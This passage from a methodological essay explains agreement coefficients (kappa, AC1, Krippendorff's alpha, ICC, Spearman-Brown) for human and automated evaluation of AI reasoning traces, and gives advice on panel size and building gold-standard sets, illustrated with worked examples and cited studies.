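Both situations arose in AVCORP's coherence scores. The two human annotators passed every trace, so kappa between them is undefined. The automated judge failed one trace, so each human agreed with it on 199 of 200, which gives a kappa of 0 and a PABAK of 0.99.

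Small samples make this more likely. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had two researchers check labels that a language model had assigned to Reddit posts about harm from AI. For three of the six kinds of label, one researcher gave the same verdict every time. The two researchers agreed on 75% to 87.5% of these labels. Kappa was 0 for all three kinds, while AC1 ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. Rowe and colleagues take the AC1 values as a sign of strong reliability. But for the kind with the lowest agreement, one researcher accepted all 12 labels and the other rejected 3, so there was no error that both identified.

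*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) found the same pattern among clinicians diagnosing personality disorders. In one group of 10 patients, one interviewer diagnosed paranoid personality disorder once and the other never did, which gave a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.89. The paper recommended AC1, which Gwet, one of its four authors, had devised.

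Gwet's 2008 example is similar. Two raters judge whether each of 125 people has a trait. They agree on 118, all of whom they mark as having it. One rater marks the trait absent in 2 people, and the other in 5 different people. Scott's pi is −0.03, while AC1 is 0.94. Gwet says one would expect these raters to be highly reliable. They may well be good at their job, but these data can't show whether they would agree on who lacks the trait.

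If an evaluator passes every trace, perhaps all the traces were sound, or perhaps the evaluator wasn't reading them. A gold-standard set that includes flawed traces would show which.

### An experiment with bars

Most of this dispute rests on algebra and invented tables, because researchers rarely know how much of the agreement between real people is due to guessing. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) tried to measure it in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars online. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew which answers were right. They assembled 384 rating sessions of 100 pairs each from 9,950 pairs of judgements. The sessions differed in the number of categories (two to eight), in difficulty (a difference of eight pixels down to one), and in how unevenly the items were spread across the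 categories.

If two people are guessing between the two longest bars, they should agree on the wrong one about as often as on the right one. The researchers therefore estimated chance agreement as twice the rate of wrong agreement, and defined true reliability as percent agreement minus chance agreement. They then tested how well seven indices predicted true reliability, using directional r-squared. This is the share of the variation in true reliability that an index accounts for, with a minus sign if the index falls as true reliability rises.

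| Measure | Directional r-squared | Average, all sessions | Average, even split | Average, 99-to-1 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reliability | – | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Percent agreement | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Bennett's S | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Pi and alpha did as badly as kappa, and their averages were within a few thousandths of kappa's. The seventh index, by Perreault and Leigh, reached 0.60. Percent agreement was too high by an average of 13 percentage points, but it ranked the sessions best.

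Zhao and colleagues attribute this to difficulty. Chance agreement was 2% in the easiest sessions and 38% in the hardest, because people guessed when they couldn't see a difference. None of the coefficients takes difficulty into account. The chance estimates used in kappa, pi and alpha even tended to be lower in sessions where people guessed more.

This part of the finding probably applies to reasoning traces too. An evaluator is more likely to guess when judging a dense olympiad proof than when judging three lines of algebra, and the formulas don't account for that. But there are several reasons to doubt that percent agreement would predict reliability as well for arguments.

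Flawed reasoning is usually harder to recognise than sound reasoning because the evaluator has to find the flaw, and someone who skims will tend to pass everything. A bar, by contrast, is equally easy to judge whichever category it belongs to. If two evaluators each call a random 95% of traces sound without reading any, they will agree on more than 90% of them. Their percent agreement would be higher than that of A and B, who did read the traces, but their kappa would be about 0.

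Guessing is a reasonable explanation when two people choose the same wrong bar, but two mathematicians who accept the same false step may both have found it convincing. In that case, doubling the rate of wrong agreement would give the wrong figure for chance agreement.

The experiment's design also gave percent agreement some advantage. True reliability was calculated as percent agreement minus another quantity, so the two had to move together to some extent. That can't explain why kappa fell to 0.04 in the most uneven sessions while true reliability stayed at 0.56. The gap between percent agreement and S doesn't apply to two-label tasks, where S equals PABAK and rises and falls exactly in step with percent agreement. S did worse in this experiment only because the number of categories varied.

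Zhao and colleagues ask for more experiments to test their results. For now, the results are good evidence that a low kappa on an uneven set doesn't prove that the evaluators are unreliable, but much weaker evidence that a project judging proofs could rely on percent agreement alone.

### Does AC1 repair kappa?

Vach and Gerke (2023) argue in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that AC1 measures something different from kappa. In the 200-trace example, Scott's pi puts chance agreement at 0.711, which is how often two people would agree if they labelled at random while keeping the overall balance of labels. AC1 instead uses 0.289, which is how often they would disagree. With two labels, these numbers always add up to 1. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which is why it rises as flaws get rarer while kappa falls.

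AC1 can be high even when two evaluators' labels are unrelated. If each evaluator calls a random 90% of traces sound, kappa is 0, as it should be, but AC1 is 0.78. Vach and Gerke give a more extreme case, in which two raters each give one label to 90% of items and never both give the other label to the same item. They agree on 80% of items, the lowest agreement possible at those rates, and kappa is −0.11 while AC1 is 0.76.

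Gwet also claims that AC1 is less biased than kappa, meaning that it comes closer to the true reliability. Vach and Gerke reply that Gwet defined the true value using the same model of guessing that AC1 is derived from, so AC1 was bound to come closer. They do not rule out a separate role for AC1, but they object to criticising researchers for using kappa and urging them to switch. In AC1's favour, Menzner and Leidner cite simulations in which it often varied less from sample to sample than several kappa estimators, though this stability is useful only if AC1 estimates the right quantity.

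Kappa's estimate of chance agreement describes evaluators who, when unsure, keep using each label at their usual rate, while the estimate in Gwet's AC1 describes evaluators who toss a fair coin. Kappa's assumption seems more realistic, because someone who has read a proof and found no error will usually call it sound. But kappa's estimate also treats every trace as if the evaluators were unsure about it, whereas AC1 allows them to be certain about most. AC1's assumption seems more realistic on this point, and it is a good reason to suspect that kappa overestimates chance agreement. Neither coefficient combines the two more plausible assumptions.

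### Verbal bands and cut-offs

Researchers often translate a coefficient into a word. The most popular scale comes from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called values up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They admitted that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but recommended them as a useful guide. Krippendorff is stricter and advises relying on data only if alpha is at least 0.80, and drawing only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.80.

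On the Landis and Koch scale, a kappa of 0.48 for A and B is moderate. On a scale by Fleiss that Wongpakaran and colleagues reproduce, it is "intermediate to good". By Krippendorff's rule, an alpha of 0.48 is too low for the project to use the labels at all. The interval for kappa, 0.31 to 0.65, spans three of Landis and Koch's bands, from fair to substantial.

A team that reported AC1 could describe agreement on the same labels as substantial. But Landis and Koch devised their scale for kappa, and Vach and Gerke argue that nobody should apply it to AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* repeats this warning. The random labellers show why, since their AC1 of 0.78 would also count as substantial agreement.

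Krippendorff's cut-offs have a firmer purpose, which is to stop researchers from drawing conclusions from unreliable data. But alpha depends as heavily on prevalence as kappa does. In the easiest sessions of the bar experiment, true reliability averaged 0.82 and alpha averaged 0.485, so the cut-offs would have rejected many sessions in which people judged the bars well. The evaluators in the earlier example, who are right 92% of the time, would get a kappa of 0.71 or 0.31 depending on the traces, and alpha would be almost the same. They could therefore pass the 0.667 threshold on one set of traces and fail it badly on another.

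No single threshold suits every use of the labels, either. If each trace has one correct label, at least 30 (7.5%) of A and B's 400 labels are wrong. A team building a benchmark might tolerate only 2%, and would have to resolve the disputed traces before using the set. A team training a reward model on many thousands of labels could perhaps tolerate 7.5% if the errors were random.

James describes a proposal to judge a coefficient against a repetition of the same labelling task rather than a universal cut-off. This is fairer because a repetition on similar traces has similar prevalence and difficulty. To judge whether the labels are fit for use, a project also has to check them against a gold-standard set and decide in advance how many errors of each kind it can accept.

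### Which coefficient to use, and what to report with it

If the same two people label every trace, Cohen's kappa is a reasonable main coefficient. The project should report how often each of them said "flawed", because a difference in strictness can raise kappa. Pi or alpha would work just as well and will give nearly the same value if the two rates are similar.

When different people label different traces, Fleiss' kappa works if every trace has the same number of labels, and Krippendorff's alpha works even if the number varies. Both pool everyone's labels, which can hide one very lenient evaluator. Listing each evaluator's rate of "flawed" labels will usually reveal the problem if the traces were assigned at random.

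Alpha is the natural choice when some labels are missing, but it can use only traces with at least two labels. In the Open Proof Corpus, for example, any coefficient would describe only the tenth of proofs that had a second judge. This is fine if a project picks at random which traces get a second label. If the project asks for a second opinion mainly on doubtful traces, the coefficient will probably understate agreement on the rest. If evaluators skip the traces they find hard, the coefficient will overstate agreement.

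When flaws are rare, a report should first give specific agreement on "flawed" and the number of traces it is based on. If 2% of traces are flawed, a random sample of 200 contains about four, which is too few to learn much from. A project can add traces that are more likely to contain errors, but kappa then applies to the enriched set and not to the ordinary workload. The report can include AC1 or PABAK alongside kappa to check how much the result depends on how chance agreement is estimated, but neither should replace kappa simply because it is higher.

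Menzner and Leidner advise choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results, and reporting it with observed agreement, the prevalence of each label and at least one alternative coefficient. But papers often report kappa-type coefficients without considering uneven label frequencies, sample size or the annotators' expertise, according to a review of 591 language datasets by Klie and colleagues, cited by James.

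A good report on A and B would fit in a few lines. They independently labelled 200 traces and agreed on 85% of them before any discussion. Kappa was 0.48, with a 95% interval of about 0.31 to 0.65, and AC1 was 0.79. A called 18% of the traces flawed and B called 17% flawed. Specific agreement was 0.57 for "flawed" and 0.91 for "sound". The report should also give the four counts, 150, 14, 16 and 20, so that readers can calculate other coefficients.

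## Agreement coefficients for graded scores, and how many evaluators are needed

Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement equally. If two evaluators score a proof from 1 (worthless) to 5 (complete), a 3 against a 4 counts as much as a 1 against a 5. But evaluators who give a 3 and a 4 may differ only over how much a small gap in the proof matters. If one gives a 1 and the other a 5, at least one of them has probably misread it. Coefficients for graded scores give more weight to larger differences.

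### Partial credit for near misses

Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, gives each disagreement a penalty between 0 and 1:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is the distance between the two scores divided by the largest possible distance. With quadratic weights, it is the square of that fraction. On a five-point scale, the penalty for scores of 3 and 4 is 0.25 with linear weights and 0.0625 with quadratic weights. The penalty for scores of 1 and 5 is 1 with either.

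Suppose two pairs of evaluators each score 100 traces. Every evaluator gives each of the five scores 20 times, and each pair agrees exactly on 60 traces. On the other 40, the first pair's scores are one point apart, while in the second pair one evaluator gives a 1 and the other gives a 5.

| | First pair: one point apart | Second pair: four points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0.60 | 0.60 |
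| Unweighted kappa | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Linearly weighted kappa | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.90 | −0.60 |

Two people who scored at random, using each score equally often, would have an average linear penalty of 0.40. The first pair's average is 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10, so their weighted kappa is 1 − 0.10/0.40 = 0.75. Unweighted kappa is the same for both pairs.

A quadratically weighted kappa of 0.90 can also overstate agreement. Suppose that in 20 of the first pair's disagreements, one evaluator gives a 3 and the other a 4, and the project counts a 4 or 5 as correct, as the NaturalProver study did. The two evaluators then give opposite verdicts on 20 of the 100 traces, and kappa for the verdicts is only 0.58. A project that converts scores into verdicts should also report agreement on the verdicts.

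Krippendorff's alpha also has versions for graded scores. Interval alpha squares the difference between two scores, so a one-point disagreement counts the same anywhere on the scale. Ordinal alpha assumes only that the scores have an order. To find the distance between two scores, it counts all the scores in the data set that lie between them, adds half of those at each end, and squares the total. Suppose the evaluators have given 10 ones, 6 twos, 4 threes, 100 fours and 80 fives. Before squaring, the ordinal distance from 1 to 2 is (10 + 6)/2 = 8, and from 4 to 5 it is (100 + 80)/2 = 90. After squaring, a disagreement between a 4 and a 5 counts far more than one between a 1 and a 2. Interval alpha is easier to defend when the rubric awards marks that add up, and ordinal alpha when the scores are ordered labels such as "poor", "fair" and "good".

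AC2 is the weighted version of Gwet's AC1. On a five-point scale with quadratic weights, it estimates chance agreement as 0.9375 times the sum of share × (1 − share) over the five scores. For the two pairs above it gives 0.90 and −0.60, the same as quadratically weighted kappa, because the evaluators used all the scores equally often. When most scores are the same, the two coefficients differ widely.

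### Why a correlation misses severity

Researchers sometimes report the correlation between two evaluators' scores instead. Suppose one evaluator gives three traces scores of 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1 because the scores rise together, but the first evaluator scores every trace two points lower. If 4 is the pass mark, the first evaluator passes none of the traces and the second passes two.

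James warns about this case and recommends treating correlations as measures of association rather than of reliability in the strict sense. Rank correlations such as Spearman's have the same weakness because they depend only on the order of the traces. One alternative is the concordance correlation coefficient, which lowers the ordinary correlation when the evaluators' averages or spreads differ. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is a more common alternative.

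### The intraclass correlation

The ICC treats each score as the sum of an overall average, the quality of the trace, the severity of the evaluator and a residual. The residual covers everything else, such as a missed error or one evaluator's dislike of a particular method. When several evaluators score the same traces, analysis of variance can estimate how much trace quality, evaluator severity and the residual each vary.

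Suppose the variance in scores is 0.60 between traces, 0.10 between evaluators (severity) and 0.30 residual, for a total of 1.00. The ICC is the share of the variance that comes from the traces. Differences in severity count as error for absolute agreement but not for consistency, because a constant difference leaves the order of the traces unchanged. Averaging three evaluators' scores reduces the error variance to a third.

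| | One evaluator | Mean of three evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute agreement | 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10 + 0.30) = 0.60 | 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40/3) = 0.82 |
| Consistency | 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30) = 0.67 | 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30/3) = 0.86 |

A team could truthfully report any of these four numbers, so it should say which one it calculated. Absolute agreement is the right form when the score itself matters, for instance when the project has a pass mark or trains a reward model on the scores. It is also right when different people score different traces, since a trace can then get a low score just because its evaluator was severe. Consistency is enough when the same evaluators score every trace and the project only needs to know which traces are better.

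Whether to use the coefficient for one evaluator or for the mean of several depends on how the project will use the scores. If three people score a trial set but only one person will score each trace in the main round, the coefficient for one evaluator applies.

Statistical software labels these forms with two numbers. In James's guide, the first number is 1 if a different random group of evaluators scores each item, 2 if the same evaluators score every item and represent a larger pool, and 3 if the same evaluators score every item and are the only ones of interest. Type 2 measures absolute agreement and type 3 measures consistency. Type 1 counts both severity and the residual as error because it can't separate them. In the example, this again gives 0.60 for one evaluator. The second number is 1 for a single score or k for the mean of k scores, so the 0.86 in the table is ICC(3,k).

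The ICC is closely related to the other coefficients for graded scores. *k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) cites a 1973 proof by Fleiss and Cohen that quadratically weighted kappa is equivalent to an ICC. Interval alpha is usually close to ICC(1,1).

### When nearly all the scores are the same

The ICC also depends on how much the traces differ in quality. Suppose the same evaluators score traces from a much better model, and the variance between traces falls from 0.60 to 0.05. The evaluators differ from one another as much as before, but absolute agreement for one evaluator drops from 0.60 to 0.05/0.45, or 0.11. Statisticians call this restricted range, and kappa drops for a similar reason when flaws are rare.

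The coherence scores described earlier, where alpha was slightly below zero although the annotators' scores were close, are an example. The two annotators in *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* also scored the evidence that language models had extracted from German fact-checking articles. Their full results, all on a scale from 0 to 10, show how poorly alpha tracks the size of the differences:

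| What the annotators scored | Interval alpha | AC2 | Average difference | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence: correctness | 0.073 | 0.734 | 0.75 | 76% |
| Evidence: coherence | 0.248 | 0.877 | 0.48 | 90% |
| Evidence: completeness | 0.138 | 0.653 | 1.30 | 46% |
| Justification: correctness | 0.419 | 0.764 | 0.73 | 76% |
| Justification: coherence | −0.043 | 0.822 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Justification: completeness | 0.108 | 0.733 | 1.32 | 56% |

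Coherence of the justifications has both the lowest alpha and the smallest average difference. The study attributes the low alphas mainly to how little the scores varied. This explanation is convincing for coherence, but less so for completeness, where the annotators were more than a point apart on about half the items.

The low alphas may also be partly due to how the study prepared the scores. Each annotator scored the output of three models for each claim, and the study averaged those three scores before calculating agreement. Averaging removes any difference between the models, which the study set out to compare. Alpha therefore shows whether the annotators agreed about which claims the models handled well overall. They could have agreed that one model was better than another without raising alpha.

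An alpha near zero means the scores can't show which justifications were more coherent than others. This is a problem for a team that wants to rank the justifications, but a team that only needs to know whether they are generally coherent can accept it.

AC2 has the opposite problem. In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), two experts with doctorates in tax law scored a language model's structured summaries of Italian court judgments from 1 to 5. Both experts scored 28 legal issues on nine qualities, including how well the model had restated the judge's reasoning. Exact agreement ranged from 64% to 100%, and AC2 from 0.93 to 1.00. The researchers regard kappa as uninformative on its own because most items got the same score, and they conclude that the experts shared a standard.

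As with AC1, though, two people who scored at random could reach similar values. The experts' averages lay between 4.32 and 5.00. Suppose two people each give a 5 to a random 80% of items and a 4 to the rest. They agree exactly on 68% of items and differ by one point on the other 32%, so the average quadratic penalty is 0.32 × 0.0625 = 0.02 and their weighted agreement is 0.98. AC2's estimate of chance agreement is 0.9375 × 0.32 = 0.30, so AC2 is (0.98 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or 0.97, while weighted kappa is 0. The tax experts may well share a standard, but they would need to score some bad summaries to show it.

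A very wide range of values can make poor scores look reliable. Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, had people record when events happened in a video. Every trained evaluator had an alpha above 0.9 against the reference times, well over the usual cut-off of 0.8, yet one made relatively large errors. This was probably because the events were spread over the whole video, so the errors were small compared with the differences between the times.

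Beckler and colleagues propose setting a threshold by simulation instead. They started from 300 reference times, each the average of three experts' measurements, and added known amounts of constant and random error to create 4,900 artificial evaluators. They calculated alpha and the size of the error for each one. They could then find the largest error compatible with a given alpha and choose a threshold based on how much error they could tolerate. The resulting threshold was much stricter than 0.8 and excluded the inaccurate evaluator.

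A project that scores reasoning could do the same with a gold-standard set, for example by testing how far alpha falls when an evaluator is half a point too lenient. The result would hold only for traces that vary as much as those in the set. A team should therefore report the distribution of scores, the average difference between evaluators and the share of pairs within one point alongside whichever coefficient it uses.

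### How much a panel improves reliability

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability grows when a project averages more scores. Let r be the reliability of one evaluator's score, and set the total variance to 1. The traces then contribute r to the variance and error contributes 1 − r. Averaging k scores leaves the traces' contribution unchanged, because every score of a trace reflects the same quality. If the evaluators' errors are independent, averaging divides the error variance by k. The reliability of the mean is therefore

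r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.60 and k = 3, this is 1.80/2.20, or 0.82, as in the ICC table. Turning the formula round gives the number of evaluators needed to reach a target reliability R:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

| One evaluator | Mean of 2 | Mean of 3 | Mean of 5 | Mean of 10 | Needed for 0.80 | Needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 16 | 36 |
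| 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1 | 3 |

Adding a second evaluator improves reliability the most, and each further one improves it less. Three evaluators are enough for many purposes if a single evaluator's score is already fairly reliable, but not if it is mostly noise.

For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) paid 46 contractors $35 an hour to judge how relevant documents were to search queries. Each contractor had at least a bachelor's degree in the relevant subject. The contractors answered four increasingly strict questions about each document, and the strictest question they answered "yes" to set the grade, from 0 to 4. At least three contractors graded each of the 2,268 documents, which gave 7,080 grades.

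Interval alpha for one contractor's grade was 0.571, and 77.8% of pairs of grades were within one step of each other. The ICC for the mean of a panel was 0.802. For a panel of three, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 3 × 0.571 / (1 + 2 × 0.571), or 0.80. Alpha and the ICC are therefore consistent, but the match hardly tests the formula, since both come from the same grades and variance estimates.

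An alpha of 0.571 is too low for even tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's rule, while an ICC of 0.802 counts as good on a common scale. The ICC is the relevant figure because Schmidt and colleagues base their analysis on panel means. That level of agreement may not carry over to reasoning traces, because the study left out five coding and theorem tasks in which a document's relevance depends on its line of reasoning.

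For the strictest question, contractors judged whether a document resolved the query completely. Only 11.8% of the yes-or-no answers were "yes". Kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846, a gap that is typical when one label is rare. Each figure implies that two contractors agreed about 88% of the time. Specific agreement on "yes" works out to about 0.48, so when one contractor called a document complete, another agreed only about half the time.

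Wong and Paritosh tested the formula more directly. They started with a well-known set of 353 word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity. A single rating had a reliability of 0.590, and the mean of all 13 had a reliability of 0.950. The researchers then collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair from crowd workers. Single ratings from the two sets agreed with an alpha of 0.574. The 13-person means agreed with an alpha of 0.940, close to the 0.946 that Spearman-Brown predicts from the single-rating figure. The formula closely predicted the reliability of larger panels even when the researchers estimated r from only two ratings per pair.

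Wong and Paritosh point out that projects often publish the reliability of single ratings even though everyone who uses the data works with averages. They advise reporting both, because the single-rating figure describes the labelling process and the figure for averages describes the resulting data. The Spearman-Brown formula applies only to averages, and Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes on yes-or-no labels. A project that uses votes can measure their reliability by having a second panel judge the same traces.

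The formula also assumes that evaluators' errors are independent. If every evaluator gives fluent proofs an extra point, the calculation counts that point as part of the proofs' quality, and a larger panel will repeat the same mistake more consistently.

### A panel that judged reasoning

Rating how similar two words are is much easier than judging an argument. A closer comparison is an experiment in which 15 people scored the reasoning in 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. All had done or were doing a research degree in the humanities and had marked essays. They used a detailed rubric adapted from one that US intelligence agencies use to check their own reports, and practised with it for two hours beforehand.

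The reliability of a single rater's total score was 0.37. Reliability averaged 0.61 for panels of three and 0.77 for panels of six, and was 0.90 for all 15 raters. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.63, 0.78 and 0.90. The experimenters recommended at least three raters per report, and warned that real reports would be harder to judge than the invented ones.

Three raters may be too few for many uses. With r at 0.37, a reliability of 0.80 requires seven raters. That number is uncertain because the 95% interval for r ran from 0.27 to 0.50. The project would need five raters at the upper end of that interval and 11 at the lower end.

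Changing the rubric was much cheaper than adding evaluators. One of the eight criteria asked whether a report used visual information effectively, and raters agreed poorly on it. Leaving it out of the total raised the reliability of a three-person panel from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the panel would have. Before hiring more evaluators, a team should therefore check whether one criterion is causing most of the disagreement. But it should drop that criterion only if the project can do without it, because removing an important criterion can also raise reliability.

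### More traces or more evaluators per trace

Suppose a team can pay for 600 readings. Grading a solution in Hard2Verify took 90 minutes on average, so 600 readings at that rate would take 900 hours. The team could assign one evaluator to each of 600 traces, or three evaluators to each of 200.

If the aim is to estimate a model's average score, more traces are usually better. With the variances from the ICC example, and if the evaluators share the work equally, the variance of the estimated average is

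0.60 / number of traces + 0.30 / number of readings + 0.10 / number of evaluators

Both plans have 600 readings, so only the first and last terms can differ. The standard errors, in points on the scoring scale, are:

| Plan | Ignoring severity | 3 evaluators in total | 30 evaluators in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 traces, one evaluator each | 0.039 | 0.19 | 0.070 |
| 200 traces, three evaluators each | 0.059 | 0.19 | 0.083 |

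The first column applies when the team compares two models and the same evaluators score both in equal proportions, because severity then cancels out. In that case, scoring 600 traces once gives a clearly smaller error. But if the team needs the average score itself, the number of different evaluators matters most. With three evaluators, their severity accounts for nearly all the error, so the two plans have almost the same error. Statistical models can estimate each evaluator's severity and adjust for it, but they can't show whether the whole group is too harsh.

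Theoretical work partly supports the preference for more items. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt on comparisons with two possible outcomes. Under their assumptions, a team with a large enough budget can do better by labelling new items than by relabelling old ones.

Using several evaluators per trace is better when the project needs an accurate score for each trace, such as for a benchmark or a gold-standard set. Scoring 600 traces once each gives scores with a reliability of 0.60, and adding another thousand traces would not make those scores more reliable. Using three evaluators per trace raises the reliability to 0.82.

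Validating an automated grader can also require several human scores per trace. The usual test is to correlate the grader's scores with human ones, and errors in the human scores lower the correlation. If one person scores each trace and those scores have a reliability of 0.60, even a grader that measured quality perfectly would reach a correlation of only about √0.60, or 0.77. Against the mean of three people's scores, it would reach about 0.90. Scoring more traces would make the estimated correlation more precise but wouldn't raise it.

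This may partly explain why a second rater was worth the money in *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which also measured a correlation. The study paid crowd workers to help test explanations of what individual neurons in a neural network respond to. Before the main round, the researchers plotted expected error against cost for different numbers of raters. Each judgement cost $0.004, and they could spend about $0.70 per explanation. Two raters per input gave the smallest error at most budgets. When the researchers combined the ratings with another model's predictions, one rater was usually best, but two did almost as well at this budget. They chose two raters and 90 inputs per neuron, with an expected error of 12% to 16%.

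Some tasks need far larger panels. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) looked for the best number of raters per item for testing whether one model performs better than another. It used ratings of toxic language and of the safety of chatbot conversations, on which people's views differ widely. In simulations that ignored each rater's habits, the best numbers were 9 for toxicity and 40 for safety. When the simulations included those habits, the numbers rose to 20 and 100, and the total budget had to grow. Proofs probably need far fewer evaluators, because views differ less on whether a step follows. Ratings of how persuasive or clear an argument is may be closer to the safety ratings.

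The number of available traces can also determine how a team spends its budget. If a team wants to know how well a model did on the six problems of one olympiad, it can't add problems, so it has to spend any extra money on more solutions to the same problems or on more evaluators.

Many teams don't need to give every trace the same number of evaluators. A team that mainly wants an average can have one evaluator score each trace and a second evaluator score a random tenth of them. This costs 10% more and lets the team estimate the reliability of a single score. If the team later decides to publish a score for each trace, it can use the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate how many evaluators each trace would need.

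## Building a gold-standard set with two evaluators

The labels in a gold-standard set have to be more trustworthy than one person's opinion, so a common method is to have two people label every trace separately and then settle the traces on which they differ. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) did this for 2,598 traces, with two of six annotators assigned to each. The traces were responses to questions that require combining facts from several passages of text. The researchers wanted to know how often a trace fails to answer the question even though the text supports every step.

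### Choose traces so that rare flaws appear

If 5% of a model's traces are flawed, a random sample of 100 contains about five flawed ones. A kind of flaw that occurs in 1% of traces has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample. An automated grader that always missed that flaw could then get a perfect score.

In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), a study of how language models react to wrong messages from other models, two annotators classified 60 traces and agreed on 59. Kappa was only 0.66 because 97% of the traces fell into one category. These figures imply that the annotators agreed on just one trace in the rare category, which is far too few to show whether they could recognise others like it.

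A team can add traces that are likely to be flawed, such as those with a wrong final answer or on which automated graders disagree, but it should also keep a random portion. Suppose an automated grader flags 100 of 1,000 traces. The team labels 50 of the flagged traces and finds 30 flawed, then labels 50 of the others and finds 2 flawed. Although 32% of the labelled traces are flawed, the team should expect only about 9.6% of the whole collection to be flawed, with 60 flawed traces among the 100 flagged and 36 among the other 900. By this estimate, the grader misses more than a third of the flawed traces. The team could not have discovered this by labelling only flagged traces.

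Faulty questions also need to be removed before labelling starts, or evaluators will disagree about traces that nobody could judge. Chu and colleagues had two other people check 1,300 questions without seeing any model's answers. They excluded 434, mostly because the text lacked a necessary link between facts or the question was ambiguous. The screening kept 278 of 300 questions from one benchmark but only 255 of 600 from another, so the results describe answerable questions rather than the original benchmarks.

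### Pilot the rubric

In a pilot, a few people label a small batch, and the team uses their questions and disagreements to fix the rubric. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) advises filling this batch with difficult and borderline cases. If such cases first appear midway through the main round, the team may have to change a rule and relabel everything it affects. The paper also suggests that experts run the first pilot and the intended evaluators run the next, because experts may rely on knowledge they never wrote into the rubric.

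In one review, only 22% of the papers that used human annotation mentioned a pilot, and only 10% mentioned refining the labels or guidelines. Some of the others may have done both without saying so.

Pilot traces should stay out of the final set because the evaluators have already discussed them. In their physics study, Yeadon and colleagues held out nine questions. To provide worked examples, the lead author labelled the traces for three of them and also recorded a training video. Six annotators then labelled the traces for the other six questions.

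### Label independently and blind

Each evaluator should work without seeing the other's labels, the model's name, or any label a program has proposed. Someone who knows that a trace comes from a leading model may read it less carefully. If both evaluators know, they may overlook the same errors, and their agreement will look like evidence that the trace is sound.

Chu and colleagues hid the models' names and gave each of the three models' answers to a question to a different pair of annotators, so no annotator could judge one answer by comparing it with another. The annotators judged the steps before seeing the model's submitted answer, and decided whether the reasoning supported that answer before seeing the correct one. This order makes it harder for them to check the conclusion instead of the argument, as the language models in Yeadon and colleagues' experiment tended to do.

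If both evaluators work through the traces in the same order, they will both be tired when they reach the last ones. Shuffling the list separately for each evaluator spreads the effects of fatigue and practice over different traces.

### Compute agreement before anyone discusses the labels

Evaluators A and B from the earlier example agreed on 170 of 200 traces, for a kappa of 0.48. If they then discuss the other 30 and settle on a label for each, their percent agreement rises to 100% and their kappa to 1. But neither has become a more reliable judge of the next trace, and the figures would be the same if the more confident evaluator had won every argument.

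Agreement is useful because it predicts how closely two people working alone with the same rubric would match. It can only do this if the evaluators label independently. Letting them correct "obvious slips" before agreement is calculated will also make the figure too high, because people working alone will keep making slips.

*Multiple goals and time constraints*, an interview study of physicians, was right to report agreement only for labels assigned independently. In the first round, a researcher and a second coder discussed their labels so extensively that the study did not calculate reliability. Another coder then used the revised instructions to label four transcripts independently, and Krippendorff's alpha for that round was 0.72. In *ADRA-Bank* (2025), a benchmark for AI research assistants, two experts labelled every item and agreed on 96.05% before adjudication, with a kappa of 0.89.

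A single figure for a whole project can hide which judgements were hard. Chu and colleagues report each one separately:

| What the annotators judged | Share with the commoner label | Percent agreement | Alpha | Specific agreement on the rarer label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this step supported? | 90.0% | 95.1% | 0.726 | 0.754 |
| Does the trace pursue the question asked? | 94.0% | 97.1% | 0.739 | 0.755 |
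| Does the trace support the submitted answer? | 94.1% | 97.7% | 0.797 | 0.809 |
| Is the submitted answer correct? | 81.4% | 99.7% | 0.990 | 0.992 |

Percent agreement is at least 95% in every row. But when one annotator called a step unsupported, the other agreed only about three quarters of the time, whereas they almost never differed over whether the answer was correct. If a team published only the settled labels, readers would have no reason to trust the step labels less than the answer labels.

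### Settle the differences, revise the rubric and freeze the set

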